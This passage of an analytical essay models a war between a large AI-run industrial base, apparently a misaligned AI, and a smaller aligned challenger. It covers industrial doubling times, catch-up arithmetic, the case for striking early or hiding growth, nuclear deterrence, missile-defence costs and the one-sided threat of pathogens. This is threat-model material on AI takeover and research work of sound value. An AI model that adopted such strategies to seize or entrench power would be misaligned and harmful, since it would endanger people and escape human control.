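| Chip plants | Gradually, as existing chips fail | Years | A second plant, a large stock of chips |

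Chip plants come closest to being a single point of failure today. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that the most advanced plants use, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. Destroying a chip plant would leave existing chips working, though. An incumbent with several years' supply of chips could fight most of a war without making more, although it could not expand its computing capacity, so a challenger that needs a quick result would gain little from attacking the plants.

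A blackout stops factories and computers within seconds, but engineers can often restore part of the supply within days. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's power system since 2022 and caused long blackouts, yet Ukraine's drone output grew many times over in the same period. Drone workshops can run on generators, but a chip plant or an aluminium smelter needs far more power and can suffer lasting damage from an interruption. Attacks on the grid may therefore shut down heavy industry while only hindering drone assembly.

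### What this is worth at ten to one

If an incumbent with 100 units of resources and a challenger with 10 spend the same share on attacks, the challenger needs a cost-exchange ratio ten times the incumbent's to destroy as much as it loses. But losing 10 units would take 10% of the incumbent's resources and all of the challenger's. For equal percentage losses, the challenger needs a ratio a hundred times the incumbent's, as under Lanchester's square law. That falls to about 33 times if the incumbent commits 20 units a year and the challenger 6.

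To survive, the challenger has to keep the incumbent's ratio of units destroyed to units spent very low. If the challenger can rebuild 2 units a year and the incumbent spends 20 units a year on attacks, the ratio can be no higher than 0.1. If the incumbent spends 60, the limit falls to about 0.03. In the shelter example the ratio was still 1.6, so shelters alone are not enough unless weapons are much more expensive relative to the machines they destroy. The challenger would have to combine shelters with hardening, movement and cheap interceptors. Even then, hiding half of its base does little good if its only power plant is in the other half. An estimate that already assumes a high cost per kill should leave bunkers out of the position multiplier, because otherwise it counts their protection twice.

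Dislodging the incumbent by destroying its industry piece by piece is slow. If the challenger commits 6 units a year to attacks and each unit destroys 3 of the incumbent's, it needs five years to reduce the incumbent from 100 units to 10, even if the incumbent rebuilds nothing. If the incumbent's industry really depends on a single link, such as one chip plant, one successful attack could be enough. But the incumbent knows its own supply chains better than its enemy does, and with 100 units it has enough industry to duplicate the plant. The challenger's chance is therefore best before the incumbent sees a reason to build a second one.

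## How a smaller base could outgrow a larger one

An AI-run industrial base can use its output to expand itself. If the challenger's base doubles faster than the incumbent's, the resource ratio R falls even without a battle. Growth could therefore offset a larger disadvantage than skill or fortification can, provided the challenger survives long enough and has room to expand.

### How fast industry could copy itself

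In a human economy, building more factories soon stops being worthwhile because nobody is left to staff them. Robots remove that limit, so growth depends on how quickly the existing machines and buildings can produce more of both. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as the factories together can make every part of every machine they use.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates in two ways that such a base would at first double in about a year:

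- US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it needs about two years to produce its own worth. Working day and night under AI management could cut this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers on $40,000 a year pays for itself in five months. The cost of building new factories for the robots, and building them quickly, stretches this to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

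Practice would then make robots cheaper. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They suggest that the doubling time might eventually fall as low as days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison is weak because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, while an industrial base has to start from ore and sunlight.

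Damon Binder's 2026 series of calculations follows the materials through the whole economy. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. Let x be the list of all industries' outputs. If nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate g, all output goes to three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Ax is what industries use up as inputs, Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is new capital. The largest g that some mix of industries can sustain is the von Neumann growth rate. In an economy with only one good, 100 units of machines might make 150 units a year, use up 60 as inputs and need 11 to replace worn-out machines. The remaining 79 become new machines, so g is 0.79 a year and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.79, or about 10.5 months.

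Binder's result for US production methods happens to be the same 0.79, after counting the robots and computers that replace workers. It assumes that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency. Other assumptions change the result:

| Assumptions | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours | 0.56 | 15 months |
| Emergency working hours | 0.79 | 11 months |
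| Emergency hours, with construction lags and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with machines running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Known production methods, chosen to suit cheap robot labour | 1 to 2 | 4 to 8 months |

These are maximum rates. An economy that reinvests only half of its output would double every 20 months, according to Binder.

Construction lags cut a base's growth rate by a larger share the faster it would otherwise grow. If new capital takes L years to start producing, a base that would grow at rate r without the lag grows instead at the rate g that solves g × e^(gL) = r. With a six-month lag, a rate of 0.8 per year falls to about 0.59, and a rate of 3 falls to 1.45. Better machines therefore raise growth by less and less unless construction also speeds up. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, and Binder thinks robot crews working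 around the clock could finish a typical plant in three to six months.

The fastest rates in the table come from making capital cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it will be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life. The economy can also do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Older methods also help, because American industry since 1947 has replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but used more capital per unit of output. With robot labour this cheap, a steel mill of 1947 design may be a better choice than a modern one. The direction of these effects is fairly clear, but their size is much less certain because nobody has built a factory designed to last only a few years.

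At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar power cuts the growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year in a version of the model without construction lags, because solar plants take 1.6 years to recoup everything that went into them. An incumbent that doesn't care about the climate could burn coal and gas, while a challenger that protects people might have to give them up. If the two sides grew at these rates, R would rise from 10 to almost 20 within a year.

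Binder also estimates that, with better technology, solar power could in principle double about every 16 days, even after counting the factories that make the panels. This assumes thin panels that need to last only one year, along with storage and a 1,000-kilometre grid. The figure is a limit for the energy sector alone. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which could easily grow more slowly.

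### Starting from the wrong factories

The one-year estimates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation and about two more to double again, though machinery output would rise much sooner.

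A challenger that takes over ordinary human industry would still have to make this transition, which an established incumbent has probably finished. If the challenger's first doubling takes four years and the incumbent doubles every year, the incumbent grows 16-fold in that time, so R rises from 10 to 80.

Human workers may offset some of the loss. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work: a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving to manual jobs. An aligned AI is more likely than a hostile one to have willing workers. This gain would come only once. Extra workers also produce little without machines and materials, so the full tenfold increase looks optimistic for a base under blockade.

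### Would chips hold everything back?

Skeptics of fast growth often point to chip-making. One reader of Binder's series argued that the industry is so complex and has such long lead times that even enormous spending might not double advanced chip output every year. A chip shortage might appear at the first doubling or only at the fourth.

Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs, even at pessimistic prices. Planners can also compensate for long lead times by expanding the chip industry early. He conceded that he had not studied the problem in detail, and that his data might be too coarse to show a bottleneck within a broader sector. His answer also assumes that AI needs about as much computing as a human brain. If it needed a thousand times more, this would seriously slow growth until costs fell.

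In Binder's full calculation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing, at today's working hours, lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years. His summary understates this effect, saying that even a tenfold increase would not affect growth much.

The objection is also stronger for the challenger than for a whole economy. Input-output tables treat every industry as if it could be any size, but a base of 10 units may have only one chip plant, or none. A challenger with a large stock of chips could postpone the problem for a few doublings, and one that can use older, simpler chips has less of a problem.

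### The catch-up time

Suppose the challenger's base doubles every Tc years and the incumbent's every Ti years. After t years, the resource ratio is

R(t) = R × 2^(t/Ti − t/Tc)

The two bases are equal when R(t) = 1. Taking logarithms to base 2 and solving for t gives

catch-up time = log2(R) × Tc × Ti ÷ (Ti − Tc)

The table applies this to an incumbent that doubles every year and a challenger that starts at one tenth its size. The last column shows how much the incumbent has grown by the time the challenger catches up.

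| Challenger's doubling time | Catch-up from 10 to 1 | Catch-up from 100 to 1 | Incumbent's growth, from 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 2-fold |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10-fold |
| 9 months | 10 years | 20 years | 1,000-fold |
| 11 months | 37 years | 73 years | 100-billion-fold |

The catch-up time depends far more on the gap between the two doubling times than on the initial disadvantage. Raising R from 10 to 100 only doubles the catch-up time, but lengthening the challenger's doubling time from 6 months to 9 triples it. A challenger that grows only slightly faster than the incumbent has no realistic chance of catching up, as the thousandfold and larger figures in the last column show.

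With equal technology, the challenger would probably grow more slowly than the incumbent. If it spends 3 of its 10 units on people and its growth falls in proportion, it doubles every 1.4 years instead of every year. If the incumbent reinvests everything, R climbs from 10 to 28 in five years. If the incumbent reinvests only half, the challenger catches up, but only after almost 17 years.

The challenger could double in six months while the incumbent takes a year only if the challenger had better production technology or the incumbent neglected growth. Binder's range of doubling times for known methods is four to eight months, so a base could reach this speed without new science. But the incumbent can use the same methods, so the challenger's advantage from them lasts only until the incumbent adopts them.

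### Why faster growth usually favours the leader

With steady doubling times, a tenfold lead stays tenfold if both sides grow equally fast. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines what happens if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output buys more labour and research. The simplest version makes the growth rate proportional to size:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

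Y0 is the starting size, and k sets the speed of growth. If k is 0.005, an incumbent with 100 units doubles in a year, then in six months, then in three months. A challenger with 10 units and the same k needs ten years for its first doubling. R, the ratio of the incumbent's size to the challenger's, rises from 10 to 19 after one year and to 73 after a year and nine months. The formula makes the incumbent infinitely large after two years, so it can only describe a period before some physical limit slows growth.

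Davidson raises several objections to his own argument. A country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with one another, so a country or bloc would need more than half. No country makes everything it needs, and leaving the world market might temporarily cut its output to a third. Neither objection helps the challenger much, because the incumbent already has 91% of the two sides' resources and has no reason to trade with its enemy.

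Davidson gives more weight to the spread of technology. A follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Keeping robots and chips from a rival would take a large, well-coordinated effort, and he doubts that the United States would make that effort. An incumbent run by AI systems that share one goal might manage it more easily, since it would have no competing firms eager to export. But in a war, a challenger can take apart wrecked or captured machines and copy them.

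In the formula, a side's technology also depends only on its own size, but the two sides in the running example start with the same technology, so they would begin with the same doubling time. The incumbent would gradually pull ahead because its factories gain ten times as much experience each year, unless the challenger copies the improvements quickly enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario AI 2027, thinks copying would often be too slow. He argues that if AI speeds up progress a hundredfold, a six-month lead is worth 50 years of military development at today's pace. Even a small country might then outgrow the world. Davidson replied that followers would get equally good AI once rapid software progress ended, and would have time to catch up if the industrial expansion still had years to go. They disagree mainly about how far AI software would race ahead, how fast factories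 could double at that point, and how long the leader could keep its AI to itself.

Kokotajlo's argument could favour a challenger with a newer and better AI. But he withdrew one of his own examples, in which a small country has a six-month lead over a rival with more than ten times as much computing, because the rival would catch up quickly. The challenger is in a similar position, so a lead in AI design helps it only if it can use the lead to build factories before the incumbent, with its larger computing capacity, catches up.

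### When a lead closes and when it widens

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, gives a mathematical condition for this. Let X be the leader's lead in the quality of its AI and Z its lead in how widely it uses AI, both as logarithms. Without hardware limits, and once any initial head start has ended, the leads change as follows:

dX/dt = a × X + β × Z

dZ/dt = ρ × X + b × Z

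The numbers a and b are negative if copying and imitation erode each lead. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology widens its use. If a and b are both negative, the leads shrink only when

a × b > β × ρ

Suppose imitation erodes each lead by 20% a year, so a and b are both 0.2 and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the leader's advantage fades. The advantage keeps growing if both are 0.3, because their product is then 0.09. A leader can therefore pull away even if rivals copy it constantly and its AI does not improve itself.

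In 4,000 simulations that varied the assumptions, the leader and follower converged in about a fifth of cases, and in half of cases the leader's income per head reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because the range that Sytsma sampled for a made divergence likely from the start. More than 60% of that range is positive, and a positive a means that better AI directly speeds up further AI progress. Convergence in this model also means equal output per head, so a small challenger that converged with a large incumbent would still have fewer factories.

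In Sytsma's model, the follower can restrict the leader's technology and hardware once the leader's income is five times the follower's. Strong restrictions at that point prevent a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only about 12% of the cases with it. A challenger that appears when the incumbent is ten times as large is too late to act at that point. The model leaves out war and loss of control, so it cannot show whether bombing the incumbent's chip plants would work better than trade restrictions.

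### Growing under attack

A larger enemy is unlikely to leave the challenger alone while it grows. Suppose the incumbent keeps its base at a constant size and spends all its growth on attacks. If those attacks have a cost-exchange ratio of q, the challenger's base changes at the rate

dC/dt = (ln 2 ÷ Tc) × C − q × (ln 2 ÷ Ti) × I

C and I are the sizes of the two bases. The first term is the challenger's growth and the second its losses. The base grows at first if

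q < (Ti ÷ Tc) ÷ R

If the incumbent is ten times the challenger's size and both have the same doubling time, the challenger grows only if the incumbent destroys less than 0.1 units for each unit it spends. If feeding and sheltering people slows the challenger's growth by 30%, that limit falls to 0.07. If the challenger doubles twice as fast as the incumbent, the limit rises to 0.2.

Small differences near the limit lead to opposite outcomes, because a growing base can absorb its losses more easily each year while a shrinking one cannot. The table assumes that both bases would double every year without the war.

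| Incumbent's cost-exchange ratio | What happens to the challenger's 10 units |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | They overtake the incumbent after 4.2 years |
| 0.09 | They overtake it after 6.5 years |
| 0.11 | They are gone after 3.5 years |
| 0.15 | They are gone after 1.6 years |
| 1.6 | They are gone after five weeks |

The last ratio is the same as in the example of a machine hidden among ten shelters, so growth does not remove the need for much better protection. If both sides have equal doubling times, the incumbent only delays the outcome, without changing the limit, by using part of its growth for attacks and reinvesting the rest. The model assumes a constant cost-exchange ratio, but the ratio could change with size, since a larger incumbent might find hidden factories more easily and a larger challenger has more to hide.

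If the challenger grows faster than the incumbent, waiting helps it. Suppose the challenger doubles every six months, the incumbent doubles every year, and the incumbent's cost-exchange ratio is 0.3. An attack now would wipe out the challenger, because 0.3 is above the limit of 0.2. A year later, R has fallen to 5 and the limit has risen to 0.4, so the same attack would fail. An incumbent that understands this will strike early, and a fast-growing challenger has a strong reason to hide how fast it is growing.

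Growth alone does not make it easy for the challenger to dislodge the incumbent by bombing. An incumbent with 100 units that doubles yearly adds about 69 units a year at first, while the challenger adds about 7. Even if the challenger put all its new units into attacks, it would need a cost-exchange ratio of 10 just to stop the incumbent from growing.

### Arming now or reinvesting

A factory cannot make more factories while it is making weapons. If a base doubles every year, one factory reinvested for three years becomes eight, which can then make eight times as many weapons. According to the turnpike theorem, a related result in economics, the best plan for almost any goal over a long enough period is to build up the fastest-growing mix of industries first and switch to the desired product near the end.

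For a war that starts on a known date, the best time to switch is 1.44 doubling times beforehand. Suppose the challenger has 10 units, doubles yearly and expects war in five years:

- If it makes weapons from the start, it has about 35 units of weapons and still only 10 units of industry when the war begins.
- If it reinvests for about 3.6 years and then makes weapons, it has 118 units of each.

If the incumbent makes weapons for the whole five years, it ends with about 347 units of weapons but still has 100 units of industry. It then has about three times as many weapons as the challenger, but the challenger has more industry. If the incumbent follows the same plan as the challenger, it keeps its 10 to 1 lead in both weapons and industry.

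A challenger that only reinvests is vulnerable to an early attack. After three years it has 80 units of industry and no weapons, while one that armed from the start would have 21 units of weapons. A challenger that doesn't know when the attack will come should build some protection from the beginning, even though this slows its growth. Spending half of its growth on shelters and interceptors halves the cost-exchange ratio it can tolerate, from 0.1 to 0.05, so the protection must cut the incumbent's actual ratio by more than half to be worthwhile.

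A challenger that only wants to survive can stop reinvesting once its defences are strong enough, although it will have to expand them if the incumbent keeps growing. One that wants to dislodge the incumbent generally has to keep reinvesting for years and risk being attacked before it is prepared.

### When the room runs out

Growth eventually meets limits of land, energy and materials. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Minerals would last much longer, although miners would have to dig up poorer ores. Solar power on Earth has a higher limit than oil. Covering all land with panels of Binder's design would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses today.

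Limited land rules out the slower routes to catching up. Suppose the incumbent starts with about as much energy as the world uses today and doubles every year. Each side can have at most half of the land when the challenger draws level, so the incumbent can grow only about 165-fold by then. A challenger that doubles every nine months would draw level only after the incumbent had grown 1,000-fold, so both would run out of land first. To catch up before the land runs out, the challenger has to double in about eight months or less.

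A smager challenger can catch up if the incumbent reaches its limits to growth first. If the incumbent stops at 100 units, a challenger that starts at 10 and doubles yearly will match it in 3.3 years, even if it grows no faster than the incumbent once did. Forethought makes the same point about countries, arguing that followers catch up once a leader exhausts the possibilities of new technology.

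The challenger can outgrow the incumbent only if it still has room to grow. If the incumbent's territory can support 400 units and the challenger's only 40, R returns to 10 once both are full, however fast the challenger grew. The incumbent probably also holds most of the unused land, ore and sunlight.

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so space has far more room for growth. Forethought points out that a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space while it is ahead, even if it takes only a share in proportion to its size. It is an open question whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. If it could, a small challenger that reached the asteroids before the incumbent might escape the limits of its territory on Earth. But the incumbent has ten times the industry and can probably launch more machines sooner, so the challenger's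 chance depends on the incumbent delaying.

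## Weapons of mass destruction as equalizers

Skill, terrain and growth improve the challenger's odds in a war. Nuclear weapons can protect it even if it would certainly lose, because it could still do terrible damage to the incumbent before losing. An incumbent that expects this may decide not to attack. The challenger's safety then depends much less on how many factories it owns than on what it could still destroy after the incumbent has struck.

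### The equalizing power of the atom

The French air force general Pierre Gallois, chief architect of France's nuclear force, called this "the equalizing power of the atom". Nonfiction.fr's *The past and future of nuclear deterrence* connects the phrase with states that feel militarily weaker than an adversary. Gallois reasoned that a deterrent has to be proportional to the prize it protects, as Peet (1964) explains in *De Gaulle's Force de Dissuasion*. The Soviet Union might accept losing 20 million people and a third of its industry to annihilate the United States, but hardly to eliminate France, so a much smaller force could protect France. Gallois thought that even Hungary could probably have avoided Soviet occupation in 1956 if it had been able to inflict the equivalent of three Hiroshimas.

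Peet also describes credibility as the military means multiplied by the will to resist, so that a threat has no effect if either is zero. Adding the effects of an enemy's first strike and its defences gives a simple test. Deterrence holds if

N × s × d × w × L > G

N is the number of weapons the challenger owns, s is the share that survives a first strike, and d is the share of the surviving weapons that get through the incumbent's defences. w is the chance that the challenger would retaliate. L is what the incumbent loses to each weapon that arrives, and G is what it gains by eliminating the challenger.

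Suppose the challenger has 100 weapons, of which 10% survive an attack and half of those get through. Retaliation is certain, and each arriving weapon destroys one of the incumbent's 100 units. If it attacks, the incumbent expects to lose 5 units. It would gain perhaps 4 by conquering the challenger's 10 units, since captured industry rarely yields more than about 40% of its former output, so the incumbent has no reason to attack.

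The resource ratio R does not appear in this formula. The incumbent's size matters indirectly, because a richer incumbent can buy more sensors and weapons, which lower s, and more interceptors, which lower d.

### What a second-strike force needs

A second-strike force is a set of weapons that can still be used to retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives three reasons why nuclear weapons suit this purpose: they are small and easy to hide, each one is so destructive that an attacker has to find nearly all of them, and missile defences let some through.

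The second reason, the difficulty of destroying every weapon, is the most important for a small power. If the challenger has 50 weapons and the incumbent has a 90% chance of destroying each one, the incumbent has about a 0.5% chance of destroying all 50. Even at 99% per weapon, that chance is only about 60%. These figures assume that the weapons survive or fail independently, which is too optimistic for the challenger if they all depend on the same hiding method, since a sensor that can find one submarine may find the whole fleet.

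Experts disagree about how certain retaliation has to be to deter an attack. Optimists argue that a small chance of losing a couple of cities deters almost any rational attacker. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation should be assured. Press notes that nearly every nuclear-armed country has taken the pessimists' view when building its force. China was the exception for years but has since moved towards assured retaliation.

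### North Korea against the United States

North Korea is the extreme case of a weak nuclear power facing a strong one. South Korea's central bank estimated its GDP at a little over $30 billion in 2024. US GDP was about $29 trillion, roughly 900 times as much, and the US military budget was around 30 times North Korea's GDP. At that GDP ratio, the ratio-form contest function with m = 1 would give North Korea about a 0.1% chance of winning a war with the United States. Yet it remains independent and openly threatens the United States with its missiles.

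Nuclear weapons cannot fully explain North Korea's survival. It first tested one in 2006, more than half a century after the Korean War ended in an armistice. Throughout that time, it had China as an ally and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul. Nonfiction.fr's article mentions that when a war doesn't happen, nobody can say with certainty why. North Korea's case shows that a state can survive despite a huge economic disadvantage, but it doesn't provide a multiplier that could be used in estimates for other cases. In a world of two AI-run industrial bases, a challenger would also have no ally comparable to China.

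### Better aim and better sensors

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since the 2000s that technology is making nuclear forces easier to destroy. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 study, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Press's later chapter estimates that two land-based US warheads had a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have a 96% chance now. At those rates, an attack on 200 silos with two warheads each would have left about 42 intact in 1985 and would leave about 8 now.

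Better sensors have had a similar effect on hidden weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. An attacker can now combine radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and process the data much faster. Submarines can be vulnerable too. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how vulnerable its submarines were. Press calls submarines "fail-deadly" because an enemy breakthrough can turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most vulnerable, with no warning to its owner.

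Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), objected that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for extending their argument to American missile submarines. The gap is serious because an attacker who destroys every silo but misses one submarine has failed. It is also hard to fill because of secrecy. Press writes that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely, and that even Russia and China probably don't know how well their own forces would survive.

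Lieber and Press expect the strongest countries to keep secure forces and weaker ones to struggle to do so. They don't claim that deterrence is finished, but their forecast is unfavorable for a challenger with a tenth of its enemy's industry. Press recommends deploying several kinds of weapon, some protected by concrete and others mobile. If each of three kinds has an independent 20% chance of becoming easy to find or destroy, the chance that all three do is under 1%. He thinks a technically advanced country with a limited budget could afford two or three kinds.

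### What it costs to stop a missile

An incumbent that cannot find every weapon could try to intercept those that survive. The arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze proposed in the 1980s that such defences should be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that expanding them should cost less than expanding the attack. *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that critics suspected Nitze of wanting to trade the American programme away in arms talks, but the test is useful here because it compares what each side would have to spend to expand further.

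On recent estimates, defending against a nuclear missile attack costs far more than mounting one. *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike* (Moric and Kadyshev, 2025) calculates what the United States would need to spend to stop 90% of an attack with 500 to 6,000 warheads, assuming the technology works. At that rate, 50 out of 500 warheads would still get through. If each interceptor succeeds 90% of the time and can tell warheads from decoys, the defender spends on average 8 times as much as the attacker. If each succeeds half the time and decoys fool it, the defender spends 70 times as much.

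An incumbent with ten times the challenger's resources could sustain a defense-to-offense spending ratio of 8 to 1 but not 70 to 1. If the challenger spends 1 of its 10 units on missiles, the incumbent must commit 8 of its 100 units to defense in the first case and 70 in the second. According to IFSH's *Forecasting Costs of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense Against a Major Nuclear Strike*, a summary from Kadyshev's institute, the United States might bear such a disadvantage against smaller nuclear powers, but probably never against Russia or China.

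In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system matching the president's order for Golden Dome, the planned US national missile shield, would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that $743 billion of this would pay for interceptors in orbit, which could deal with only ten long-range missiles launched at once. The interceptors must hit a missile within minutes of launch, but satellites in low orbit keep moving around the planet, so CBO assumes 7,800 in orbit to keep 20 within reach. Each would last about five years.

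That comes to about $74 billion for each missile in a simultaneous launch. If the defender's cost rises in proportion to the number of missiles, and each extra missile costs the attacker as much as $1 billion, a deliberately high guess, the defender still pays 74 times as much. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) adds that an attacker could overwhelm the few interceptors in range by launching many missiles together, or first open a hole in the constellation with cheap ground-based weapons.

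General Guetlein, who heads the Golden Dome programme, rejects outside cost estimates. He said the estimators simply scale up the price of older systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But he has also told lawmakers that the orbiting interceptors meant to hit rising missiles won't go into production if they prove unaffordable (Defense One, 2026). Without space-based interceptors, CBO's total falls to $448 billion.

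These cost ratios describe a defence against a full attack. After a disarming strike, the defence faces only the few weapons that survived. A shield that can stop 10 missiles is almost useless against 500 but might stop most of a retaliation with 5. Press therefore worries about the combination of accuracy, sensors and defences. The same ratios also make it very hard for the challenger to shield its own population. At 8 to 1, the incumbent could spend just over 1 unit on missiles and force the challenger to spend all 10 of its units on stopping them.

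### Would advanced AI find the hidden weapons?

Much of the recent argument is about whether AI, building on better sensors, could leave nuclear forces vulnerable to a preventive strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence may make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, reducing the risk of retaliation after such a strike. Autonomous weapons might also knock out command systems very quickly. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. The retired US general John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, makes the narrower point that AI able to find submerged submarines reliably could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

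An owner can lose confidence that its weapons would survive an attack before they actually become vulnerable. If it suspects that an enemy can find them, it may put them on alert and interpret ambiguous signals in the worst way. A challenger in this position might start the war it was trying to prevent. Defense Priorities describes the worry that smaller nuclear states would strike early and massively in a crisis to avoid losing their weapons.

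The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but that the attacker is unlikely to be certain enough of success to justify the risk. The attacker would have to destroy silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines all at once, or cut off every commander who could order a reply. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a first strike is suicidal as long as both powers can credibly retaliate.

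AI can also help the hiding side. Press mentions a debate over whether it will be as good at producing false signals as at seeing through them, and notes that even the doubters expect operators of nuclear forces to feel less confident. The outcome depends on how much data the searcher has. The United States learned to hunt Soviet submarines by watching their habits for years and practising on real patrols. An incumbent that controlled the oceans and the sky before the challenger appeared could do the same, so the challenger should expect a lower s than any present nuclear power of similar size.

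### Deterring and compelling

A threat can aim to prevent an attack or to make an enemy give something up. The second aim, compelling, is much closer to what the challenger needs to dislodge the incumbent. To test whether nuclear weapons help states compel, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force an opponent to change course. States with nuclear weapons got their way in about a fifth of cases, and states without them in about a third.

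This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a nuclear arsenal is a general-purpose tool of blackmail. It doesn't prove that nuclear weapons make threats weaker, since nuclear powers may make harder demands or get easy concessions without an open threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation is that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using them over anything less than survival would do the user too much harm. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's related point from 1957 that a threat that risks Armageddon is hard to believe. Matthew Kroenig's study of crises between nuclear powers concluded instead that the side with the larger arsenal usually prevails, though in this war that side would probably be the incumbent.

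In the running example, suppose the challenger demands 45 of the incumbent's 100 units, which would leave the two sides equal, and threatens to fire all 100 of its weapons otherwise. Half would get through and destroy 50 units, more than the challenger demanded. However, the incumbent would then destroy the challenger with what remained, so it might see only a 5% chance that the challenger would carry out the threat. Its expected loss from refusing would then be 2.5 units, compared with 45 from complying, so it would refuse.

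Firing the weapons would not dislodge the incumbent either. The incumbent would still have 50 units to the challenger's 10, the challenger would have used up its arsenal, and much of what the challenger hoped to take over would be in ruins.

### What an AI incumbent would fear to lose

Gallois's strategy depended on threatening cities. France aimed its weapons at Moscow and Leningrad because Soviet leaders could not treat millions of deaths as an ordinary loss. A misaligned AI may have no population that it values, and its backup copies would survive any single strike. It could still lose machinery, energy, computing power and time. Nuclear explosions can also disable power grids and unprotected electronics beyond the area they destroy.

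The incumbent's growth would make this damage easier to accept. An incumbent with 100 units that doubles every year replaces a loss of 5 units in about four weeks. If it plans centuries ahead, it may consider a four-week delay worthwhile to remove a rival. The challenger's arsenal would also have to grow to remain as strong a deterrent, because 5 units are 5% of the incumbent's industry today but would be only 0.6% after three more doublings.

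Dispersal weakens the threat further. If the incumbent spreads its industry over 1,000 equal sites instead of 100, each arriving weapon destroys a tenth of a unit, and five weapons destroy half a unit. But by the earlier rule of thumb, ten small plants cost 2.5 times as much as one large one, so a nuclear threat might slow the incumbent's growth even if the challenger never carries it out. Sites that are hard to split, such as chip plants, would remain its most vulnerable points, and an incumbent that depends on only two or three of them is more vulnerable than its total size suggests.

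The challenger might hesitate to kill people who live near the incumbent's factories, particularly after its own side has already lost, and the incumbent would lower its estimate of w accordingly. A threat against remote industrial sites would be more credible than one against populated areas. The challenger could also build its own data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises, so that an attack on them need not kill its people. The nuclear powers did much the same with their missile silos.

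### Why pathogens threaten only one side

Biological weapons reverse the equalizing effect because pathogens infect living cells, which machines lack. The incumbent can therefore threaten everything the challenger exists to protect without exposing itself to the same harm. Human governments have reason to fear that a disease would spread to their own populations, but an incumbent that needs no people does not. A biological attack would also leave the factories intact for the incumbent to capture, whereas a nuclear attack would destroy some of them.

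The nearest equivalent on the challenger's side is malicious software that spreads through the enemy's machines. It is a weaker threat because the incumbent can restore clean copies or disconnect the affected systems, while deaths are permanent. The challenger's computers could also be vulnerable to the same software.

The challenger would have to deter a biological attack by threatening the incumbent's machines, which works only if it can tell who caused an outbreak. It would also need defences, such as clean air, medical stocks and early detection. If these raise its spending on people from 3 units to 5, it has 4 units left for war instead of 6, and the ratio of committed resources rises from 3.3 to 5 even before the incumbent mobilizes. An aligned AI that could operate its weapons without human help might still be able to retaliate after an epidemic had killed everyone it was trying to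 protect, which gives the incumbent some reason for caution.

### Whether deterrence would hold

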